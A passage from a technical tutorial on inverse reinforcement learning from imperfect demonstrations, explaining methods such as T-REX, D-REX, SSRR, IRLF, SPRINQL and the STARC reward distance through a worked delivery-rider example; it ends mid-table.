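The method describes each trajectory by several cost features, such as time taken or distance from the target, for which less is always better, and never estimates these thresholds. If a new trajectory scores no higher than the demonstrated one on every feature, the demonstrator should accept it whatever weights she gives them. For the rider, a trip on B takes 14 minutes and crosses no markets. Route C takes 12 minutes and also crosses none, so she should accept it on any day when she was content with B. Route A takes 10 minutes but crosses one market, so the method can't guarantee that she would accept it.

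To find a policy with this property, the algorithm reduces a quantity called subdominance:

Σ max(0, α_k [ f_k(new) − f_k(demonstrated) ] + 1).

The sum runs over the features f_k, and each positive number α_k sets the margin by which the new trajectory must beat the demonstration on that feature. The total is zero only if the new trajectory beats the demonstration by the required margin on every feature. Demonstrations that the policy already beats by these margins no longer influence it, so the algorithm excludes bad demonstrations without a model of noise. Under some conditions, if 20 of 100 demonstrations still influence the policy, the policy should on average be acceptable for at least 80% of new demonstrations.

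Like the satisficing method, Syed and Schapire's game requires the observer to know which direction is better for each feature. The satisficing method applies a stricter test because it compares individual trajectories rather than average performance. The satisficing method produces a policy but no reward function, so it doesn't show how much the rider minds the market. Neither method can correct her mistake of taking B, because A adds a market crossing.

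The tests covered five simulated control tasks, each with 100 demonstrations from an imperfect artificial agent. In Lunar Lander, the main version of the satisficing method earned an average of 268 points, compared with 113 for held-out demonstrations and 256 for the best of the other imitation methods. With recordings of inexperienced people playing a continuous version of the game, it earned 193 points, compared with 173 for the players. Every other imitation method scored below zero. But four of the five versions of the satisficing method did worse than the players, with scores between −487 and 6.

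A method can also be acceptable on the chosen features and still fail at the task. In the tests with artificial demonstrations, one version learned its own features from judgements of which demonstrations were acceptable. It matched or beat the Lunar Lander demonstrations on all of the engineers' original features more often than any other method, yet it averaged −269 points.

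## Using rankings, scores and failed attempts

Someone may be able to say which of two demonstrations was better even when nobody can bound the demonstrator's loss. These judgements can correct mistakes that demonstrations alone would never reveal, because people often recognise an error afterwards that they could not avoid at the time.

Suppose the rider looks back on her trips and judges that A is better than B. Then −10 − w > −14, so w < 4, however often she takes each route. When she took B by mistake on seven trips out of ten, assuming Boltzmann rationality gave an estimate of w above 4 for every β. This one comparison rules out all those estimates. Repeating the comparison would not narrow the range further, but comparisons with different trips would. If she also judges A to be worse than a 9-minute trip that avoids the market and better than an 11-minute one, w lies between −1 and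 1.

Scores contain more information than rankings. If she scores A at −10 and B at −14, then −10 − w = −10, so w = 0. The observer can find w even without knowing the penalty per minute, c. The score for B gives 14c = 14, so c = 1, and the score for A then gives 10c + w = 10, so w = 0.

Both calculations replace an assumption about how she rides with one about how she judges. If she believes that A takes 16 minutes, her judgement may be as wrong as her riding. If the judge is instead an employer who cares only about time, the two scores would be the same even if her w were 3, and the observer would learn what the employer wants rather than what she wants.

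### Learning from a ranking

The best-known method for learning from rankings is trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX), which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Most IRL methods look for a reward function that makes the demonstrations look good. T-REX looks for one that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, so all of them can be poor. It has four steps:

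1. Order the demonstrations from worst to best.
2. Draw two demonstrations at random and cut a clip of the same length from each. Label the clip from the better demonstration as the better clip.
3. Adjust a neural network, which gives a reward to each state, so that the better clip gets the higher total. Repeat this for thousands of pairs.
4. Train a new agent by reinforcement learning to collect as much of the learned reward as possible.

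The first three steps require neither the demonstrator's actions nor an environment model. Cutting clips turns a few demonstrations into many training examples, at the price of some wrong labels, since a good demonstration may contain a bad stretch. For a worse clip i and a better clip j, the network minimises

−log [ exp(R̂ⱼ) / (exp(R̂ᵢ) + exp(R̂ⱼ)) ],

where R̂ᵢ and R̂ⱼ are the total predicted rewards. The fraction is the Boltzmann probability of preferring j, with β = 1, but it now describes the judge's choice between two trajectories instead of the demonstrator's choice between two actions.

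For the rider's single comparison, the loss is log(1 + e^(w − 4)). It keeps falling as w decreases, from 0.31 at w = 3 to 0.018 at w = 0 and 0.0003 at w = −4, so there is no best estimate, just as when all the recorded trips were on A. If training stopped at w = −4, a planner would send her on a 15-minute route through the market, which it values at −11, even though route C takes 12 minutes. A ranking shows which option is preferred, but estimating how strongly it is preferred requires other comparisons or limits on the reward.

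Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games. For each game they recorded 12 demonstrations from artificial players at different stages of training and ranked them by their true scores. They hid the score and the number of lives from the network, so that it could not simply read off the ranking. The table compares the best demonstration with the new agent's average score, taken from the best of three training runs:

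| Game | Best demonstration | Agent trained with T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

The agent scored higher than the best demonstration in seven games, and more than twice as high in four. Twelve demonstrations form only 66 pairs, so a person could have supplied the whole ranking. An earlier method by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) used 3,400 comparisons during training and beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games, although its demonstrations were much better.

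T-REX trained agents to move three simulated robots as far forward as possible. Using the nine worst recordings of Hopper, a one-legged robot, it produced an agent that covered a distance of 15.1. The best of those recordings covered 3.7, and an agent trained on the true reward covered 15.9. In the worst recordings of HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot, the robot was still crawling. The agent trained on them learned to crawl almost four times as far, but it did not learn to run. With Ant, a four-legged robot, T-REX did badly when the demonstrations were better. The best of them covered 54.6, but the agent covered only 7.3.

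### Wrong rankings and misleading features

These rankings came from the true scores, which an observer would not normally have. Brown and colleagues tested the effect of ranking errors by swapping neighbouring demonstrations in the Hopper ranking, and found that T-REX tolerated up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. They then paid online workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations, collected six answers for each pair and used the most common one. The workers' rankings agreed with the true scores on 59% to 88% of the pairs, depending on the game, and the agent still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

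The workers' accuracy alone does not explain how well the agent did in each game. In Beam Rider, the workers ranked 63% of pairs correctly and the agent scored 3,457, slightly more than with the true ranking. In Pong, they ranked 80% correctly, but the agent scored −13, worse than the best demonstration. Random errors partly cancel out across many pairs, but errors from a shared misconception would not. If everyone who watches the rider thinks the main road looks more professional, asking more people only makes the wrong answer more certain.

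A correct ranking can also lead to the wrong reward. If the rider took all her trips on A on sunny mornings and all her trips on B in the rain, a reward for sunshine would explain her ranking as well as a reward for speed. Something similar happened in Pong, where the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. In Q\*bert, the learned reward predicted the true scores of unseen games poorly, but the agent found a repeatable trick, absent from the demonstrations, that earned a huge number of points. Its high score is therefore weak evidence that T-REX had recovered the right reward.

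Such errors matter more in step 4, because the new agent searches for whatever scores highest under the fixed reward function. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that this search can take the agent to states that are not in the demonstrations, where nothing has corrected the reward.

T-REX had mixed results when it learned from recordings of human novices, again ranked by true score. It beat the best novice in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but it scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice had 2,600 points, and less than half the best novice's score in Ms Pacman. These last two games require the player to find a way through a maze while pursuing several goals at once, as does Hero, where T-REX had failed before.

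Demonstrations can sometimes be ranked by when they were produced, without a judge. When Brown and colleagues ranked the robot demonstrations in the order the learning agent had produced them, the results were similar in most tests. Like the methods for demonstrators who are still learning, this approach assumes that performance improves over time, and fails if the person gets worse, for instance because she is tired.

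### Making a ranking by adding noise

An observer with no one to rank the demonstrations can make worse ones on purpose. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) does this with disturbance-based reward extrapolation (D-REX). D-REX first trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action in each state (behavioural cloning). It then runs the cloned policy several times, replacing a growing share ε of its actions with random ones, and ranks runs with less noise above runs with more. T-REX then learns a reward function from this ranking. Whatever becomes rarer as noise increases is probably good, whatever becomes more common is probably bad, and whatever stays the same is probably irrelevant.

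For this to work, the demonstrator has to be better than chance. If the rider takes A with probability p, her noisy clone takes it with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε/2.

With p = 0.7, the share of trips on A falls towards 0.5 as noise increases, so the method correctly infers that A is the better route and that w < 4. With p = 0.3, the share rises towards 0.5, so the method wrongly infers that w > 4. This second rider does worse than chance because she usually takes B and so loses more time than if she chose at random.

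In a longer task, it may not be enough for the demonstrator to be better than chance overall. Suppose a courier rides well but makes a pointless detour past a café every day. Random turns make him late and less likely to pass the café. Runs with fewer random turns are better, as the method assumes, but they also pass the café more often, so the learned reward may favour the detour.

Brown and colleagues also ask when a learned reward is good enough to beat the demonstrator. If the reward is linear in some features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most one, improvement is certain when

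J\* − J_D > e + 2δ/(1 − γ).

The left side is the demonstrator's suboptimality gap. On the right, δ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and e is the largest difference between the feature expectations of the new policy and those of the optimal one. With γ = 0.9, a δ of 0.05 adds 1 to the right side. A poor demonstrator is easier to beat than a good one, but an observer who doesn't know the true reward can't check the condition.

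Rankings reduce ambiguity quickly because each comparison excludes the reward weights on one side of a boundary. If the boundaries fall at random, each comparison excludes about half of the remaining wrong weights, so seven exclude about 99%. Real comparisons exclude fewer, because many rule out weights that earlier ones already excluded.

In tests on seven Atari games and two simulated robots, with partly trained agents as demonstrators, D-REX beat the best demonstration in every task except Pong. In Q\*bert, it exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Across the other six games, including the loss in Pong, the average gain was 39%. Brown and colleagues also checked whether the learned reward was just a bonus for staying alive. An agent that received one point for every time step did worse than D-REX in every game except Pong.

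### When more noise does not mean worse behaviour

D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels, although the experimenter also knows their values. In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) prove that, if three runs have different noise levels, the D-REX loss is lowest when the middle run's reward is halfway between the other two. If the other two runs have 0% and 100% noise, the middle run therefore gets the same reward whether its noise level is 1% or 50%.

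When noise was added to trained agents in ten tasks, their performance usually followed an S-shaped curve, which may stay flat while the noise is low, drop steeply and then level off. The position and steepness of the drop depended on the task. A four-parameter S-curve accounted for 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% under the D-REX assumption.

Their method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), estimates this curve without knowing the true reward. It first fits a rough reward and a policy to the demonstrations with adversarial IRL (AIRL), which trains a reward function to tell the demonstrations apart from the policy's behaviour. It then adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with the rough reward and fits the S-curve to those scores. Finally, it trains a new reward function so that each run's total reward matches the height of the curve at that run's noise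 level. A variant called Noisy-AIRL also adds noise during the first stage, so that the rough reward is more reliable for bad behaviour.

The table gives the correlation between the learned and the true reward in three robot tasks:

| Task | D-REX with a cloned policy | D-REX with Noisy-AIRL | SSRR with Noisy-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
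| Ant | 0.621 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

In Hopper, most of the improvement came from better noisy runs, since D-REX gained almost as much from them. In Ant, the improvement came from the S-curve. Agents trained on the SSRR rewards earned about three times as much as the demonstrations, while those trained with D-REX earned 1.4 to 1.9 times as much. For both methods, however, Chen and colleagues trained the agent on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true one, which nobody could do in practice.

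A robot arm trained with SSRR also learned to play a topspin stroke in table tennis from five weak demonstrations. Its successful strokes returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations, with more spin, and it succeeded on 75% of attempts, compared with 20% for AIRL alone. But SSRR gets its initial rough reward from a method that treats the demonstrations as good, so a mistake that the demonstrator makes every time can persist through all the later steps.

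Adding noise is a crude way to produce bad behaviour. A random turn on an empty road barely delays the rider, while the same turn at a junction may delay her by ten minutes, so a run with more noise can turn out better by luck. Random errors also look different from those of someone who is confused or careless. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) raise both problems in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, and find that degrading the policy systematically gives rewards at least as accurate as before. More recently, *Imitating the Imperfect* has questioned whether performance falls steadily with noise in complex tasks.

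### The expert as judge

Many people can judge a dish that they could not cook. Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016) build on this in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, where the expert gives each trajectory a number and someone else, or even a random program, performs it. If the reward is linear in known features, the score of a trajectory should be

v = α·f(τ),

where f(τ) is its discounted total of each feature and α is the list of unknown weights. Finding α is then ordinary linear regression. With k features, the observer needs at least k trajectories whose feature totals are not combinations of one another. Ten scores for identical trips on A would count as one. With fewer trajectories, the observer has to add a preference for weights of zero, as Ng and Russell did.

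The method requires no knowledge of how the demonstrator's actions work and no planning until the reward is complete. Another advantage is that an expert can score existing records, such as the logs of a system already in use, whatever policy produced them (El Asri, Piot and colleagues, 2016, *Score-based inverse reinforcement learning*).

Burchfiel and colleagues prove that a planner using the learned reward loses at most 2(δ + ε) if no score is wrong by more than δ and the regression misses no score by more than ε. The proof assumes that the feature expectations of both the planner's policy and the truly optimal one are averages of those in the scored trajectories. The bound includes a factor of 2 because errors can make the best policy look worse and another one look better. If the rider scores A at −12.1 and B at −11.9, each score is wrong by 2.1, and the regression fits both scores exactly.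 The bound is then 4.2 minutes, and the planner, which now prefers B, loses 4.

Smaller errors do less harm. If she rounds her scores to the nearest five, A gets −10 and B gets −15. The penalty per minute becomes 1.07 and w becomes −0.71, so the planner still takes A.

The experiments used a satellite photograph divided into 1,350 squares, in which roads were worth most and trees least. From 30 random walks, the method found a policy worth more than 80% of the optimum, even when the scores could take only five values. When each score was wrong by up to 100% of its true value, nine walks were enough to reach almost 80%. These percentages measure value above that of the worst terrain, so even an untrained policy could score above zero. A program produced the scores by adding up the true rewards and adding random errors. Burchfiel and colleagues assume that scores approximate the sum of the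 rewards along the way, but a human judge might remember mainly how a trip ended, or make allowances for bad weather.

Scores also help when demonstrators have different strengths but are equally good overall. Kim and colleagues note that ranking methods do not apply to such a group because they require strict preferences. Suppose one courier rides for 10 minutes and spends 4 minutes looking for the right door, while another rides for 14 minutes and finds the door at once. Neither is better, so the pair adds nothing to the T-REX loss. But if both trips get a score of −14, the observer can infer from the second trip that each minute of riding lowers the score by 1, and then from the first that each minute of searching does too. Riding for 10 minutes and finding the door at once would therefore score −10, better than either courier did.

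### Learning from failed attempts

A simpler judgement is whether an attempt succeeded or failed. People learning to drive produce plenty of both, and labelling them is easy. But when an attempt fails, it is unclear which part was wrong. For example, the rider may choose a quick route across the market and fail only because he drops the parcel afterwards.

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, extend the maximum causal entropy method to cover this case. Their algorithm, IRLF, looks for a policy π that maximises

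H(π) + Σ θₖzₖ − (λ/2) Σ θₖ²

subject to two conditions for every feature k:

- The policy's expected total of the feature, starting where the successes started, equals the average in the successes.
- Its expected total, starting where the failures started, differs from the average in the failures by zₖ.

H(π) is the causal entropy, and the algorithm chooses θₖ and zₖ along with the policy. For a given zₖ, the best θₖ is zₖ/λ, which turns the last two terms into Σ zₖ²/(2λ). The policy has to match the successes, and this sum is a bonus for differing from the failures. A smaller λ makes the bonus larger.

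The reward weight for each feature is the sum of two parts. The algorithm adjusts the first step by step, as in the usual fitting loop, until the policy matches the successes. The second is

(policy's total − failures' total)/λ.

If the policy crosses the market less often than the failures did, this part is negative and discourages crossings further. If a feature appears equally often in successes and failures, this part stays small, so it does not penalize the quick ride through the market. To keep the weights from swinging back and forth, the algorithm starts with a large λ, which gives the failures almost no influence, and gradually lowers it.

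The two conditions imply that failures help only if they start in different situations from the successes. The rider always starts at the depot, so matching her successful trips fixes how many minutes and crossings the policy has, and her failures can't change that. Failed trips that start at another depot could affect what the policy does there.

Shiarlis and colleagues first tested IRLF in a simulation where a robot has to reach a target and avoid a moving obstacle. In one version, the successful demonstrations showed only how to reach the target, and the failed ones showed only how to hit the obstacle. IRLF learned from both and avoided the obstacle better than the successful demonstrations did. It also earned more true reward than the standard method when the failures partly resembled the successes, and when the successes already showed everything the robot needed to learn. In the latter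 case, failures from five starting states still helped even when the successes covered 2,000 starting states. Results on a simulated factory task were similar.

They also recorded 47 trajectories in which an expert steered a real robot politely around a person, and produced 59 failures in a simulator by running into people or following them. The true reward was unknown, so they fitted one reward function to each set with standard IRL, treated these as the true rewards and generated new demonstrations from them. IRLF recovered the polite behaviour better than the standard method, but all methods avoided the rude behaviour about equally well.

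In all these tests, the failures came from agents that were in effect trying to fail. Someone trying to succeed fails in subtler ways, which makes it harder to tell what to avoid. Later work has used failures in other ways. *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) turns them into constraints on the reward. Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, train a network to measure how much an agent's behaviour differs from past failures, and use the result as an extra reward. Their agent already receives a reward, though rarely, so this is ordinary reinforcement learning rather than IRL.

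### A few expert demonstrations and many weaker ones

Hospitals have a few records of treatment by specialists and many by less experienced doctors. Training only on the specialists' records leaves most situations uncovered, while pooling all the records lets the weaker ones dominate. *SPRINQL* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) addresses this problem when the observer knows which group each demonstration belongs to and how the groups rank, but cannot run further trials.

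Suppose an expert rider makes one recorded trip, on A, and trainees make ten, all on B. Fitting Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 to the pooled record gives w = 4 + log 10, or about 6.3. If the observer instead gives the expert's group a weight of 0.8 and the trainees' a weight of 0.2, the odds become four to one in favour of A, and w is about 2.6.

SPRINQL estimates such weights from the data. It first learns a reference reward with the same pairwise loss as T-REX, plus a penalty that keeps rewards similar within each group. A group's weight is its average reference reward divided by the sum of these averages over all groups. The main step then looks for the reward function R that maximises

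Σ uᵢJᵢ(R) − max [ J_π(R) + H(π) ] − κ · (average squared difference between R and the reference reward),

where uᵢ is the weight of group i, Jᵢ(R) is its return, and the maximum is over the imitator's policies π. The first two terms are maximum-entropy IRL with weighted demonstrators. The last, whose strength is κ, keeps the scarcity of expert data from distorting the reward. In practice, the algorithm works with Q-functions and replaces this objective with a lower bound that has a single best solution. It also lowers its estimates for actions that the data do not cover.

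Hoang and colleagues tested SPRINQL on simulated walking robots and robot arms with three groups of demonstrators. For the walking robots, they used 1,000 recorded steps from the expert, 10,000 from a middling group and 25,000 from a poor one. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert, SPRINQL averaged 67.7 over six tasks. The next best method, a weighted form of behavioural cloning, averaged 15.4, and behavioural cloning on the expert data alone averaged 2.7. Removing the weighted matching, which leaves roughly an offline version of T-REX, made SPRINQL perform worse, as did removing the reference reward. The rewards it recovered correlated strongly with the true ones.

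The weaker demonstrators were copies of the expert with random noise added to their actions, so their groups were easy to rank and the demonstrators had no shared bias. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a large amount of weaker data with clearly identified levels of skill. Real records seldom have such labels, so ILEED and IRLEED estimate skill from behaviour. *Imitating the Imperfect*, from November 2026, also infers levels of expertise within a mixed data set without expert rankings.

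## Checking the recovered reward

All of these methods can produce a wrong reward function, or a wrong range of them. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain why the obvious ways of measuring the error fall short. A test on held-out data covers only situations like those in the training data, but an agent that optimises the reward will reach others. Training an agent on the recovered reward and scoring it under the true one takes a lot of computation, and a poor score may reflect bad training instead of a bad reward. Subtracting one reward function from the other is misleading even in simple cases. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a great deal but leaves the best behaviour unchanged, while rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for the same action are almost equal but lead to opposite behaviour.

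The true reward is available only in simulations and proofs. When the demonstrator is a real person, an observer can still compare candidate rewards with one another, which requires a definition of when two rewards agree.

### When two rewards count as the same

Two reward functions can have the same optimal policies without ranking all policies in the same order. With only routes A and B, any two values of w below 4 give the same optimal policy and the same ranking. Once the 12-minute route C opens, A is still best under both w = 0 and w = 1, but the rankings differ. Always taking C earns −12 under both values. Taking A on 60% of trips and B on the rest earns −11.6 if w is 0 and −12.2 if w is 1, so it is better than always taking C in the first case and worse in the second. The full ranking matters when a planner cannot reach the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones.

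Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that two reward functions order all policies in the same way exactly when a combination of three changes turns one into the other:

- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′.
- Redistribution changes what an action earns in each possible outcome but keeps its average the same.

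Potential shaping adds a state's potential Φ to the reward when the agent enters the state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. After discounting, the two terms cancel, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which is the same whatever the agent does. Redistribution changes individual rewards but keeps their average the same. In the earlier example, a lorry lengthens route A from 10 minutes to 30 on one morning in ten. A reward of −10 on clear mornings and −30 on blocked ones averages −12, so replacing both rewards with −12 doesn't change any policy's expected return.

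### A distance between rewards

Skalse and colleagues turn the stricter definition into a family of distances called STARC, for standardised reward comparison. The version that Skalse and Abate use has three steps:

1. Replace each reward function with the smallest one that shaping and redistribution can produce from it. For the rider's single choice, this means subtracting the average reward of the available routes.
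2. Divide the result by its own size, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Take the ordinary straight-line distance between the two results and halve it.

A distance of 0 means that the two reward functions order all policies alike, and 1 means that they order them in exactly opposite ways. A reward function that is indifferent between all policies lies 0.5 from every other. Here are the distances from the rider's true value, w = 0:

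| Recovered w | With routes A and B | With routes A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4.5 | 1 | 0.77 |

The estimate w = 3 is perfect in the old town but poor in the new one, so a distance between the recovered and true rewards means little unless you also state the environment.

The distance limits how much harm the recovered reward can do. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a planner replaces one policy with another that is at least as good under the recovered reward, the loss in true reward is at most a constant times the distance. The loss is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies under the true reward. They also prove that some replacement loses at least a smaller constant times the distance, so a large distance always means that the worst case is bad. With w = 3 and three routes, a planner that fully optimises the recovered reward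 moves the rider from A to C, which loses her two minutes. A coin toss between B and C is exactly as good as A under the recovered reward, but switching to it loses her three minutes.

In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, two earlier measures. Estimating the distance from samples is less reliable. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two rewards whose true distance was 0, while exactly opposite rewards came out at 1.7. The estimates still ranked the rewards in the expected order.

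### Which errors a behavioural model tolerates

The demonstrator may not act as the observer assumes. In the 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate call the observer's model robust to such an error if every reward function that fits the behaviour is equivalent to the true one.

The optimality model tolerates no error. At best, each set of actions the observer sees corresponds to one set of optimal policies, so a demonstrator who departs from the model under even one reward function leads the observer to the wrong set.

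The Boltzmann model does much better. It recovers the right optimal policies for any demonstrator who takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often, whatever the pattern of her mistakes. This covers the rider who takes A on seven trips out of ten, but not the one who takes B on seven. If the observer wants the full order of policies, the model tolerates only a wrong β, so the guarantee doesn't cover a demonstrator who is careful in some states and careless in others. The maximum causal entropy model similarly tolerates only a wrong weight on randomness.

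Robustness to a wrong β is consistent with the earlier table, even though changing β from 0.2 to 1 there moved the estimate of w from −0.24 to 3.15. Every value in that table ranks A above B, which is all the theorem guarantees. The values lead to different conclusions about route D, which did not exist when the observer recorded the trips. The theorem also requires the model to reproduce the behaviour exactly. If a minute has a fixed weight and the rider serves two customers, a model with the wrong β usually can't do this, and the theorem does not cover the best imperfect fit.

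### Small errors with large effects

The 2023 results treat two rewards as either equivalent or not, so they don't show whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the STARC distance to measure how much rewards differ, and finds that in most cases a small error in the model can cause a large error in the reward.

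If a model is continuous, meaning that a small change in the reward causes only a small change in behaviour, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can move the recovered reward almost as far as the scale allows. The Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models are both continuous. With β = 0.5, a rider with w = 3.99 takes A on 50.1% of trips, and one with w = 4.01 takes it on 49.9%. With two routes, their rewards are exact opposites, but their behaviour is so similar that an observer would need hundreds of thousands of trips to tell them apart.

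However, confusing these two riders wastes less than a second per trip. The STARC distance ignores scale, so it treats a faint preference like a strong one. Skalse and Abate note in their longer paper that the proof uses rewards close to indifference, which may be unlikely in practice. Fixing the overall size of the rewards does not remove the problem, because the rider's rewards of −13.99 and −14 are large and only the difference between them is tiny.

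Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor or the environment model is even slightly wrong, none of the three standard models can guarantee a recovered reward within any distance below 0.5 of the true one. For the discount factor, this holds whenever actions affect what happens next. In 2023 they had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor or environment model would give similar optimal policies.

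The paper's example for the discount result has three states, which can be a depot, a café and a customer. A rider can go from the depot straight to the customer or stop at the café first. Suppose going straight is worth 1 to her, both legs of the café route are worth 0, and her discount factor is 0.90. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 infers rewards of 1 for going straight, 182 for reaching the café and −200 for leaving it.

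| Reward function | Straight | Via the café, discount 0.91 | Via the café, discount 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inferred | 1 | 182 − 0.91 × 200 = 0 | 182 − 0.90 × 200 = 2 |

At a discount factor of 0.91, the inferred reward gives both options their true values, so it fits her behaviour perfectly. It is the true reward after potential shaping with Φ(café) = 200. If a planner applies her real discount factor, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and the planner sends her to the café.

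A more accurate discount factor does not help by itself. If the observer assumed 0.901, the same reversal would require rewards ten times larger, which the theorem allows. Limiting the size of rewards can prevent the reversal here. If every reward must lie between -10 and 10, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor can shift the comparison by at most 0.1, too little to overturn a difference of 1.

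Errors in the environment model affect the recovered reward through redistribution. Suppose the lorry blocks the market on one morning in ten, but the observer believes it does so on one in two. A rider with w = 0 values route A at −12. The observer could fit her choices with −24 for a clear street and 0 for a blocked one, which also average −12 under the observer's belief. At the true frequency, these rewards average −21.6, so a planner using that frequency would choose B over A. In Skalse and Abate's example, two reward functions are identical on slippery ground and opposites on firm ground.

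### How far the theorems reach

These are worst-case results, so a single pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee for a model, even if inference works well for most others. The proofs also use a very broad class of rewards, including some that hardly anyone would propose, such as a large bonus for entering a café and a larger penalty for leaving it.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge both points and describe a way to narrow the claim. If the observer can name a set of reward functions that contains the true one with 95% probability, and searches only that set, then a guarantee that holds within the set holds with 95% probability. The rider's reward comes from a restricted set of this kind, with a fixed weight on minutes, a single penalty for the market, and no terms for café deposits or a liking for lorries. But the set has to contain the true reward. If the rider really dislikes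 a hill on route B, an observer whose reward functions have no term for hills will attribute her choices to the market and infer too low a w.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion under stronger assumptions. They too first show that inference can fail. If actions are continuous, then for any data set and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the model but leads the observer to infer a very wrong reward. Their construction changes the demonstrator's probabilities at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

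To exclude such cases, they assume that a single reward best explains the data and that both the true and the assumed policies are strongly log-concave. This means that, as the reward parameters change, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards at a rate of at least c. Roughly speaking, an action that has become less attractive as a parameter rises never becomes attractive again as it rises further. Under these assumptions,

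expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) · D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the assumed policy, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. A better behavioural model then guarantees a better limit on the error.

Suppose that the rider is Boltzmann-rational with w = 0 and β = 0.21, and that the observer allows values of w from 0 to 4.5. Then c is about 0.0094. At w = 0, an observer who assumes β = 0.5 expects her to take A on 88% of trips, but she takes it on 70%, so D is 0.116. The formula limits the error in w to about 5 minutes, which is no help because the allowed range is only 4.5 minutes wide. The actual error is 2.31 minutes. If the observer assumes β = 0.25 instead, D falls to 0.0024 and the limit to 0.71 minutes, and the actual error is 0.61 minutes.

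Hong and colleagues also show that errors in the discount factor or in the believed dynamics increase D at most in proportion to their size. The café example is consistent with this bound, because the bound also grows with the largest reward allowed, and the example depends on very large rewards.

Experiments in grid worlds and Lunar Lander tested how the error in the recovered reward depends on the accuracy of the observer's model of the demonstrator. The simulated demonstrators were short-sighted, held false beliefs about the dynamics or were still learning. In a further test, the observer's model moved step by step from near-optimal play towards a policy trained to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander. The error in the reward shrank as the model improved, with no sudden failures. In each test the unknown was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so the class of rewards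 was about as narrow as it could be.

Skalse and Abate object that real data seldom single out one reward and that differences between parameters can be a poor measure of differences between rewards. They also object that Hong and colleagues leave log-concavity mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues do give a simple navigation task that violates log-concavity, and they warn that someone who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could be badly wrong without knowing it. Together, the two papers support using a narrow class of rewards with limits on their size, provided that the observer has independent grounds for believing that the true reward belongs to that class.

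### Checks an observer can make

A theorem is unlikely to guarantee that a reward inferred from real people is correct, so the observer has to test it. One easy check is to repeat the inference with other assumptions and see whether the decision changes. For the rider, the observer would vary β and the assumed duration of route A. If A takes two minutes longer than the observer thinks, the estimate of w is two minutes too high, whatever β is. In tasks with several steps, the observer also needs to vary the discount factor.

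The form of the model deserves as much attention as its parameters. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed inference far more than replacing one known bias with another. In one case, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because she does not see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much better than the near one.

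An observer can also test the reward under conditions that differ from those in the recordings. Every combination of β and w in the earlier table predicts A on exactly 70% of trips to the same customer, so more of those trips can't distinguish the combinations. Trips to the second customer can, because the market route saves six minutes there. The model predicts that route on 78% of these trips with β = 0.21 and w = 0, and on 95% with β = 1 and w = 3.15. An observer should therefore hold back whole customers or districts when fitting the model, rather than a random sample of trips.

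One can also change one feature of a situation at a time and record how the reward changes. Skalse and Abate recommend careful examination of this kind. Potential shaping can make the results misleading. For example, rewards of 182 for reaching a café and −200 for leaving it seem to show strong preferences about cafés, but they cancel out at the observer's discount factor. It is therefore safer to apply the first step of the STARC calculation before interpreting individual numbers.

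If several rewards survive these tests, the observer can find the choices on which they disagree. The bounds on two riders' losses left w between 0 and 4.5. This range settles some decisions and not others:

| Choice | Market route is better if | For w from 0 to 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
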